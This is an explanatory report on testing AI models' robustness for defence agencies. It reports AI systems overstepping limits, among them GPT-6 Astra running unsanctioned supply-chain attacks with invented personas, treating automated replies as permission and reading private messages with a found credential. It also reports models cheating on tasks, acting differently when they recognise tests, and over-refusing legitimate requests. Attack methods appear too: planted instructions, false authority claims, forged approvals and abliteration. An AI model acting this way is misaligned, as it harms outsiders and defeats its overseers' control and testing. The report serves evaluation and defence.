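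A defence agency would have to relabel the requests in a civilian refusal test before using it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests that the test labels harmful are part of the agency's authorised work. A model that refuses 88.9% of them would turn down about 178 legitimate requests. The civilian test would count these refusals as successes, but the agency should count them as failures. People who do the agency's work would need to write the requests, and each authorised request should have a close counterpart that the user has no authority to make. For example, a medic's question about treating nerve-agent exposure could be paired with one about exposing someone without detection. The agency could then tell whether the model distinguishes between the two or just reacts to the words "nerve agent".

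The scoring also has to separate refusal from ignorance. On a test of advanced biology, Beam answered 37.9% of questions correctly and explicitly refused 4.9%. Excluding refusals, it scored 39.8%. Reflection counted a refusal only when the model plainly said it was unwilling to answer, so a deliberately vague answer would count as wrong. In military use, a vague answer may be worse than an open refusal, because the user may not realise that the model is withholding information.

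### What happens when developers reduce refusals

Beam's training shows the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, Reflection used five harmful requests for every harmless one. In relative terms, the resulting safety model refused 8.3% more harmful requests but answered 10.5% fewer harmless ones. Reflection then merged it with another model trained for general ability, after which refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, Beam ended up refusing about 3.5% more harmful requests than at the start and answering about 1.6% fewer harmless ones.

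Developers can sometimes reduce over-refusal by more than they reduce resistance to harmful requests. In earlier development, Reflection increased the size of the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion weights while keeping its training data and methods the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the score on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. A larger model can probably make finer distinctions between requests that look alike. This evidence comes from one developer and one early version of the test, but it suggests that an agency may do better to choose a more capable model than to weaken a smaller model's safeguards.

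These figures measure how well the model handles harmful requests overall and do not separate plain requests from jailbreaks. A developer that reduces over-refusal could leave the refusal rate for plain harmful requests almost unchanged and still make jailbreaks easier. For example, if it trains a model to answer dangerous questions from users who say they are soldiers, any user could get an answer by claiming to be one. The agency would need to run the jailbreak test again, with false claims of authority among the attacks.

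It is safer to base access on something outside the conversation, such as an official login. Commercial models often have safeguards both in their training and in separate filters around them. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer filters switched off to reduce refusals, but left the models' training in place. Developers can therefore offer different filters to different customers. An agency could ask for a similar arrangement on a network where every user has logged in with an official identity. This would not prevent refusals that come from the model's training, and a user with a stolen or misused account would face fewer barriers.

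An agency that runs an open-weight model can go further by editing the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, a technique known as abliteration. The edited model doesn't distinguish authorised users from unauthorised ones, so a clerk who wants his colleagues' addresses will get them unless another part of the system stops him. Access rights, logs and filters then have to provide the protection that refusals did.

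Removing refusals may also make a model easier to hijack. If planted text tells an agent to write malware, a model that fails to recognise the text as an attack may still refuse because the task is harmful, but removing refusals removes that protection. Refusals offer little protection against a planted instruction to send a folder to an outside address, because the task looks like ordinary office work. An agency that has changed how a model refuses should therefore repeat its hijacking tests with both kinds of planted task.

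Keeping the refusals also creates a security risk. An adversary who knows that an agent stops work on certain subjects could put alarming text in a document so that the agent refuses to process it. In the port example, a paragraph about making explosives might keep a shipping page out of the analyst's summary as effectively as an instruction to omit two vessels. A tester can check for this by adding such text to legitimate documents and measuring how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes.

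## How does robustness stand beside the other behaviours that are measured?

An agency choosing a model needs to know both how well the model does the work and how well it withstands attack. Government testers usually measure the two separately, because a model that solves more tasks may also be easier to hijack. Any model may also do harm even when no one attacks it.

### How CAISI lays out a report

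CAISI scored GLM-5.2 in four areas. Overall capabilities included mathematics, science and software engineering, and cyber capabilities meant solving security puzzles and exploiting software flaws. Agent security meant resistance to hijacking, and safeguards meant refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI also measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. A model can do that in answer to an innocent question, so the result is weak evidence of how it behaves under attack.

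In each part, CAISI compared its own results with those of the developer, Z.ai. Z.ai had published results on general capability but none on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards. It placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in general capability, but on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had created, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI combines only the capability scores into a single figure. It uses item response theory, a method from exam statistics that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. For a model with ability *θ* and a task with difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is

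*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 71% of the time (odds of 10 to 4). CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and made a separate scale for cyber tasks.

The method assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. It would work poorly for attacks, because an attack written for one model may fail on another, and CAISI chose its attacks separately for each model.

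The four parts also do not all cover the same models. Mythos Preview scored highest on ExploitBench (57%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2), but CAISI did not include it in the hijacking and safeguards tests. The report therefore gives no robustness figure for the model that was best at building exploits.

### Why testers switch safeguards off for some tests

CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters for its capability tests but not for its hijacking and safeguards tests. A capability test is meant to measure what a model can do when nothing blocks it. Suppose a model can build a working exploit in 60 of 100 tasks, but its safeguards block 90% of attempts. With the safeguards on, it would succeed in about six tasks, and a tester might conclude that it had little cyber ability. Someone who got past the safeguards would then have a far more dangerous tool than the tester expected.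 A safeguards test is meant to measure how well the protections work, so testers need to leave in place whatever a real attacker would have to overcome.

An official needs both figures but can't multiply them to get the attacker's success rate. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time and the unprotected model succeeds 60% of the time, the attacker may succeed less than 12% of the time, because jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. The capability scores may also understate what the models could do, because CAISI left in place the refusals that came from the models' own training, and these would have lowered the scores.

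AISI's latest test of cyber capability, published in December 2026, also ran with safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without a deliberate route for attackers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of its research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

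This result shows what the models might do for someone who had got past their safeguards, but the test did not measure how hard that would be. The result may also overstate their ability against a real company, because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in its router let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

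### Do more capable models resist attack better?

An agency would have an easier choice if the most capable model were also the most robust. Greater capability could make a model either more or less robust. A more capable model may be better at recognising planted instructions, but it may also be better at decoding a disguised request or completing the attacker's task.

The hijacking contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed provides only weak evidence that more capable models resist attacks better. Across 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was −0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or slightly reversed.

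CAISI's results also fit the idea that more capable models are better at resisting hijacking. GLM-5.2 probably ranked between the closed American models and the other open-weight models on both capability and resistance to hijacking. But the American models were tested with their extra safeguards on, and their developers may also have spent more on security.

Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is substantially more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also more capable, but it is newer, so OpenAI could train it against more known attacks. The improvement may have come from that training.

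Even leading models from different companies can differ greatly in robustness. In one Gray Swan test in 2026, attackers hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as often as Claude Opus 5. Capability is a poor guide to robustness, so an agency has to measure both.

### Harm without an attacker

On 28 September 2026, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task, although no adversary had told it to. It used supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by corrupting software that the target trusts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports how often each model completed such an attack.

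| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian account of the test, describes an attack. After AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, the model proposed attacking something outside the test's scope. It chose a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It then invented several people, who made harmless contributions and posted comments supporting one another, until a simulated reviewer accepted the code.

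Vague instructions can't fully explain this. AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often sent a request for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

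A robustness score does not capture this behaviour, because a hijacking test counts only planted tasks and these runs had none. An agent with a hijacking rate of zero could still attack outsiders in 29.2% of runs. Astra's results also show that a model can do better on one measure and worse on the other. By OpenAI's account, it resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it completed more than four times as many unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations.

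The defences differ too. A filter that removes planted instructions would not have stopped Astra, because there were none to remove. Restricting an agent's access and monitoring its actions could help whether or not instructions have been planted.

An adversary might still exploit both weaknesses together by planting a message that looks like the automated reply, hoping the agent will treat it as permission for an action it already tends to attempt. Testers could measure the effect by running the same tasks with no reply, with a genuine refusal and with a forged approval.

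AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block such attacks, so 29.2% is not an estimate for the public product. AISI also warned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A count of completed attacks mixes a model's willingness with its ability, so the zero for GPT-5.5 could mean that it never tried or that it tried and failed.

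Counting attempts avoids that last problem. AISI did this in an earlier study of cheating, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of cases.

OpenAI was more favourable about Astra, saying its own evaluations showed the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious flags, about one for every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case Astra found a login credential and used it to read private messages.

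Both findings can be true, because a model can cause fewer serious problems overall but more in one particular setting. AISI used information from past incidents to create situations in which this kind of failure was likely, whereas the larger simulation covered many more tasks. An official therefore needs results from tasks like the agency's own. OpenAI noted in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

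Such failures have also happened outside simulations. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It had run the test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

### Shared test systems

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, invited companies to build a common system for testing AI. The project, MYSTIC DEPOT, has two parts. One is an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to a model, gives it tests and scores the results the same way regardless of who made the model. The other is a method for creating benchmarks that reflect government work at unclassified, secret and top-secret levels. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want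 industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* reports that the harness must also run on networks with no outside connection, and that the government plans to use it in several programmes.

Besides scoring tasks, the harness must run automated red-teaming, simulate weak or interrupted networks, and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. The Defense Innovation Unit, quoted by the journalist Michael Peck, wants to learn whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone".

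Trials of people working with an AI can reveal problems that a test of the model alone would miss. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* cites DARPA's work on AI for air combat. Test pilots could override the system and often did so too early, because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the benchmarks must be hard to game and able to distinguish different levels of performance. Suppliers must also use open models to set baselines. An official could then see how much a commercial product improves on an open model the agency could run itself.

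A common harness would be most useful if testers combined these conditions. Suppose a safeguard on a remote server checks each of an agent's actions. If the network fails, the agent must either stop or continue unchecked, and an adversary might jam the connection to force that choice. Testers would miss this problem if they ran attacks only on a working network and simulated network failures only without an attack. They could also hijack the port analyst's agent during a team trial and see whether the analyst notices that two ships are missing.

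Companies had until 24 March to respond. DoD does not appear to have announced an award, so it isn't clear how much of this anyone has built.

The Energy Department has made more progress with a narrower system. Its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir testbed in April 2026. Users upload an AI model that helps run or plan energy systems and subject it to a range of attacks. The testbed estimates how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or expose sensitive data. CESER (2026) says users can compare models to see which are most robust, and by how much.

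A ranking by robustness needs a measure of usefulness beside it. Suppose a model meant to forecast electricity demand from sensor readings ignored them and always predicted last year's average. An attacker who forged the readings could not change its forecast, so it would rank first for robustness, but it would be useless for running a grid.

In July the same organisations added Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents. CESER (2026) explains that a fixed set of challenges varies only the model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker lets users change one of these at a time and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario harder until the model fails, much as testers enlarge an adversarial patch on a truck.

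NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which also began in July, focuses on ordinary performance. Outside organisations supply datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models on data it keeps private. The evaluation so far has three tests and results for one model, but NIST (2026) plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks and will publish a leaderboard showing the uncertainty in each score. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

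Private data makes the capability scores more trustworthy, but NIST's plan contains nothing about adversarial testing. A model could lead the public-safety ranking and still fail when someone deliberately alters an image.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for combining different kinds of test. It sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The organisation still has to decide what to do when one model is better at the work and another is harder to attack.

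### Choosing between two models

Suppose an agency tests two models, again with invented numbers. Model A completes 90% of its tasks, and attackers hijack it in 8% of attack cases. Model B completes 80%, but attackers hijack it in 2%.

The agency could take a weighted average of robustness and task completion. It would first subtract each hijacking rate from 100 to get a robustness score, which is 92 for A and 98 for B. It would then decide how much weight to give each measure.

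It could instead set a minimum standard, reject any model that fails it, and choose the most capable of those that remain.

A third method is to estimate the expected loss from using each model for a year:

expected loss = failed tasks × cost of redoing each + attacks × hijacking rate × cost of each hijack

If the agency has 10,000 tasks a year, ten of which contain an attack, and pays staff $50 to redo each failed task, repeated work costs $50,000 a year with Model A and $100,000 with Model B. The choice between them depends on how much damage a hijack does.

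| Method | Setting | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Equal weights | 91 | 89 | A |
| Weighted average | 70% of the weight on robustness | 91.4 | 92.6 | B |
| Minimum standard | Hijacking rate no higher than 5% | Fails | Passes | B |
| Minimum standard | Hijacking rate no higher than 10% | Passes | Passes | A |
| Expected loss | Each hijack costs $20,000 | $66,000 | $104,000 | A |
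| Expected loss | Each hijack costs $500,000 | $450,000 | $200,000 | B |

Either model can win under each method, so an agency that reports only the winner hides the judgement that decided the result. With the weighted average, B wins once robustness has more than 62.5% of the weight, but the agency can't work out from the test results what the weight should be. The result also depends on the attacks. If testers developed attacks for each model and the hijacking rates rose to 60% for A and 15% for B, equal weights would give A 65 and B 82.5, and the choice would switch to B even though the models and weights were the same.

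A minimum standard prevents good task scores from making up for a serious weakness. The Federation of American Scientists wants DoD to standardise safety thresholds when it buys AI. But testers need enough cases to tell whether a model meets a threshold. If B's 2% came from 100 attack cases, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, above the 5% limit. If it came from 500 cases, the highest plausible rate would be below 4%.

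To calculate expected loss, the agency must estimate the cost of a hijack. In this example, B becomes the better choice when that cost exceeds about $83,000. The agency also has to guess how often adversaries will attack, and they may attack more often once they learn which model it uses. At $20,000 per hijack, A is cheaper with ten attacks a year, and B becomes cheaper once there are 42 or more.

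Some losses, such as the exposure of an intelligence source, are hard to value in money. An official could set a strict limit on hijacks that lead to such losses, then use expected loss to compare the models that meet the limit.

The calculation also needs a separate term for unsanctioned actions, because they can occur in any of the 10,000 tasks, while a hijack can occur only in the ten that contain an attack. At Model A's hijacking rate, the agency would expect 0.8 hijacks a year. At the rate of serious flags for Astra in the simulation that Socket describes, 10,000 tasks would produce about six serious flags. Those flags did not all represent equal harm, and the agency's tasks might be quite different. Still, an agency that counted only hijacks could leave out most of its expected loss.

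## How far can a good robustness score be trusted?

If testers attack the port analyst's agent 300 times and never succeed, its measured attack success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. An agent that gives way to one attack in 200 would still have a 22% chance of surviving all 300. To find the highest true rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, testers look for the rate *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

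(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

If an agent resists all 300 hijacking attempts in a test, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same figure. An agent that reads 1,000 hostile documents a day could therefore pass this test and still be hijacked about ten times a day. To rule out more than one hijack a day, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, and to rule out more than one a month, about 90,000.

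The calculation treats the attempts as independent. If the testers wrote ten versions of each of 30 attacks, the versions of each attack will tend to succeed or fail together. The evidence is then closer to 30 attempts than to 300, and the highest plausible rate is nearly 10%.

The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. Running CAISI's known attacks another thousand times would have measured their 11% success rate more precisely, but it would not have shown that tailored attacks could succeed 81% of the time.

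### Scores on a benchmark and scores in general

In February 2026, NIST addressed part of this problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which separates two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the testers might have asked. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because the testers could have happened to pick easy questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy (NIST, *New Report*).

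Keller and colleagues studied the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of ordinary questions, but the distinction applies to attacks too. Suppose testers run 30 attacks 100 times each, and 15 of them always succeed while the other 15 never do. The success rate on this benchmark is 50%, and 3,000 runs are enough to measure it almost exactly. But the estimate for similar attacks in general is based on only 30 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. The testers would need to write new attacks to narrow that range, because more runs of the same ones would not help.

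AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates ability and difficulty together, as does the method behind CAISI's capability scores. A mixed model usually gives narrower ranges for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For attacks, this would show whether a few always work or all of them work some of the time. In the first case, an agency might block those few with a filter.

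The method still depends on the test items being representative of the wider set. An adversary looks for the attack that works best on a particular model, and that attack's success rate may be far above the average, even if the average is well estimated.

### The tested system and the fielded system

A robustness score applies only to the exact system that the testers attacked, and an agency often deploys a slightly different one. A developer may update a commercial model without changing its name, in which case the earlier score describes a version no longer in use. An agency with limited hardware may use a quantised copy, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. The rounding may barely affect ordinary answers but still change how the model responds in borderline cases, such as a jailbreak that it only partly detects. The agency can check for such changes only by repeating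 the attacks on its own copy.

Even a minor setting such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, can affect robustness. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 malicious requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 configurations, which varied temperature among other settings. When they took one response per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% at all but the highest temperatures. When they took 49 responses per request and counted a success if any was harmful, the rate rose with temperature, because many requests went from almost no chance of success per attempt to a small one. An agency that raised the temperature might therefore make its system more vulnerable to a persistent attacker without seeing any change in a single-attempt test.

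Monitoring may be just as sensitive to settings. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, reports that a monitor could detect a warning signal before one small model's errors every time if the model always chose its most likely next word, but only 34% of the time if it chose with some randomness. The result comes from a single vendor and did not involve attacks, so it is only a reason to check whether settings affect monitoring.

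The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, can also raise or lower the score, as can a change of tools. The prompt might tell the agent to treat everything in a document as information and never as a command, or to follow any procedure that a document sets out.

Classifiers around the model can account for most of a good score. Suppose 40% of attacks succeed against a model on its own, and the developer's classifiers block 95% of those. Testers who attack the developer's public service will measure an attack success rate of 2%. If an agency then installs the model on its own network without the classifiers, the rate will be 40%.

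Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, found the same kind of misattribution in a capability test. They planted nine flaws in a small program and asked a model with 1.2 billion weights, tiny by current standards, to find them. With pattern-matching software and hand-written test inputs around it, the system found all nine. Without those parts, the model pointed to two of the flawed lines and could not trigger any of the flaws. The researchers had tuned the full system on these same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. But the gap between the two results shows that almost all the success came from the parts around the model.

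The difference between test and use is probably greatest on a classified network. If the network is air-gapped (not connected to outside systems), the developer cannot watch for suspicious accounts or send an urgent fix. Any classifier that runs on the developer's servers is missing unless the agency obtains a copy. However, outsiders cannot query the model directly, and it stays the same until the agency changes it. A score for the public service could therefore overstate or understate the robustness of the classified copy. Attacks that people discover after the test may also keep working on that copy until someone installs an update.

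### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

A program can check whether an agent sent a file to an outside address. Deciding whether a reply to a jailbreak is harmful takes judgement, and testers usually leave this to another AI model. If *α* is the true attack success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

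measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can seem to differ. The true rate, the judge's accuracy and the measured rates in this table come from their work, and the judge's two error rates can be calculated from them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
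| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but it makes different mistakes. Testers can correct for this if people check a sample of its decisions on each system:

*α* = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Both systems then come out at 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model. But in one study they cite, judges often mistook a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer.

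The requests themselves may not be harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the category of political activities, only one clearly broke the developer's policy. A model that sensibly answers such requests gets a worse score.

Riegler and colleagues tested how much the definition of success matters. Over 15 rounds, five copies of their small model attacked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, sharing and modifying whatever worked. Each target received 225 attacks seeking instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help breaking into a computer. Each target model judged the other's replies. One researcher then read every reply counted as a success and kept only those that gave specific, usable help. As a further check, automated graders applied StrongREJECT, a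 published rubric for scoring harmful replies.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judge counted a success | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| A researcher found usable harmful content | 45.8% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT, two graders | 42.7% and 44.0% | 11.6% and 4.9% |

As the judge, GPT-4o had often counted Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance. The two models ranked in the same order on every measure, but an agency that rejected any model scoring above 30% with the judge would have turned down both and missed the difference between them. With other models, the order could change. If the judge reported 40% for one model and 30% for another, but the first never gave usable help and the second did in 25% of cases, the second would have the better score despite being more dangerous.

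The experiment has serious limits. One person read each reply once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. The reader also skipped replies that the judge had scored as failures, so they may have missed some harmful ones. If the attacks had been independent, zero in 225 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Many attacks grew out of earlier ones, so the upper limit could be higher. Both models were out of date by mid-2026.

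Riegler and colleagues conclude that current instruments are wrong "in both directions", but their jailbreak experiment shows only that a judge can make a model look worse than it is. They cite separate work for the opposite error, in which some small models looked safe in simple tests but failed against tailored jailbreaks. The case for checking harm directly is still strong, because the automated graders also measured a much wider gap than the original judges did.

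Developers have begun to draft scales for this purpose. Riegler and colleagues describe one that Anthropic proposed in July 2026, which grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how much and how broadly it adds to an attacker's abilities, and by how easily people could find and use it. A jailbreak scores zero if public tools would give an equivalent result. An agency might want someone other than a developer to apply such a scale, since the developer's own models would be among those graded.

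### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test, such as a company with an implausible name or an inbox with only six emails. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". A robustness score could be too high if the model is more careful when it detects a test, or too low if it treats the situation as a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

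*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from the research group LASR Labs and AISI, is the most thorough recent measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. It contains 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed each record to 12 models and asked up to five questions about where it came from, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each closed-model family did best, which suggests that models released since may do better still.

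These figures show whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing one in the middle of a task and acting on it. The results also depend on which models produced the real-use records. That accounted for about 11% of the variation in the models' answers, and mixing records from different models could change the ranking.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of hidden bias in models' answers, reports that measured bias fell greatly in almost all the models when researchers added a sentence to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies with differing results. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness of a test raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on a safety benchmark, while Knecht and colleagues found little effect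 on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested cannot rule out that the model recognised the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its experiments, but that models probably sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that merely training a model on information about evaluations may make it behave more safely, with no sign of awareness in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which replicated the phenomenon on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

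Most of this work concerns bias, refusals and covert actions, so it does not show how much awareness of being tested distorts a hijacking score. Testers could estimate this by running the same attacks with and without a sentence announcing a test. A large difference would mean that the agent's resistance depends partly on whether it thinks it is being tested. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have recognised the test both times. Using the agency's own documents would make the test harder to recognise. Researchers with access to the internal signals of a specially trained model have also made it behave during a test as it did in ordinary use.

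An attacker could exploit the same tendency by presenting the agent's work as a simulation, as one participant did in the public hijacking contest. Evaluation awareness has also stopped at least one assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

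### What an auditor needs before accepting a claim

An auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports what a supplier says about its system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) lists 44 requirements for robustness audits, 43 drawn from 74 earlier studies and one added after a survey of practitioners. The requirements cover both natural and adversarial robustness, and the most relevant ones can be applied to the port analyst's agent.

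| What the auditor needs | Example for the port analyst's agent |
|---|---|
| A specific claim with a pass mark | Text planted in a web page makes the agent send out a file in fewer than 1% of cases, even after 25 attempts at each |
| The boundary of the test and its exclusions | Includes the model, filters and mail tool; excludes insiders, poisoned training data and omissions from summaries |
| The testers' level of access | They could use the whole system and read its settings, but not inspect the weights |
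| Independence | The testers had no stake in the sale, and the supplier could not edit their findings |
| A record of versions and settings | Model, level of quantisation, system prompt, permissions and filters on the day of the test |
| External components | A classifier on the supplier's servers that the testers could not examine |
| Conditions for a new test | A model update, a change to a filter or a newly published type of attack |

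The pass mark determines how much testing the auditor should expect. To support the claim in the table at 95% confidence, testers need 299 independent cases with no hijacks, or 473 with one. At 25 attempts per case, that is about 7,500 or 12,000 runs. If the supplier can run only 100 cases, Owotogbe and colleagues would have the auditor limit the conclusion to what those cases can support. If none of the 100 cases produces a hijack, they support a hijack rate below about 3%.

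Practitioners added a requirement about external components. An auditor who cannot access a cloud service or outside model that the system depends on must state how this limits the conclusion. An agency that buys an agent built on another company's model will face this problem in almost every audit.

The survey is weak support for the list. The researchers invited 1,720 people and kept 128 responses. Of those respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Approval ranged from 72% to 88% across the requirements, so the ratings hardly help an auditor decide which to drop when time is short. Nobody has tried the full set in a real audit. Official guidance is also new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released as a draft for comment in early 2026, described consistent practices in AI evaluation as "only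 beginning to emerge".

### When an imperfect test still ranks systems

A buyer might reply that none of this matters much when the task is to choose between two products. If a test misjudges both in the same way, the better one should still come out ahead. The formula for judge errors supports this. When the judge has the same error rates on both systems,

difference in measured rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in true rates

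so the order is right as long as the judge recognises real successes more often than it invents them. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, true rates of 20% and 50% would appear as 42% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, but the safer system still has the lower score.

The argument fails when the errors differ between systems, as in the example of 46% and 60%, or when the two scores measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The 89% came from choosing among 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. They also sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88%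 on the same model, though with a somewhat different judge.

Evaluation awareness may also affect some models more than others. If a newer model recognises tests more often than an older one and behaves better when it does, part of its lead could disappear in real use. A ranking is most reliable when testers give every system the same kind of attacker and number of attempts, check the judge on each system, and find a gap too large for the remaining errors to explain. Gray Swan found a gap of 92 points between Nvidia's model and Google's best, so their order would stay the same even if the scores contained considerable error.

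Even a correct ranking does not show whether the top system is safe enough to field, because every system tested may be weak. A confirmed failure can be more useful for that decision than an average score. If testers make the analyst's agent send out a file even once, the agency can repeat the attack on its own copy and see whether the file leaves the network.

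## What do defence laws and policies require?

None of the main US defence rules on AI sets an attack success rate above which officials must reject a system. Congress has ordered DoD to write standards for testing and securing AI, but has left most of the content to the department. The clearest requirement to test against an adversary who adapts applies to autonomous weapons, not to language models in general.

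### What Congress ordered for fiscal 2026

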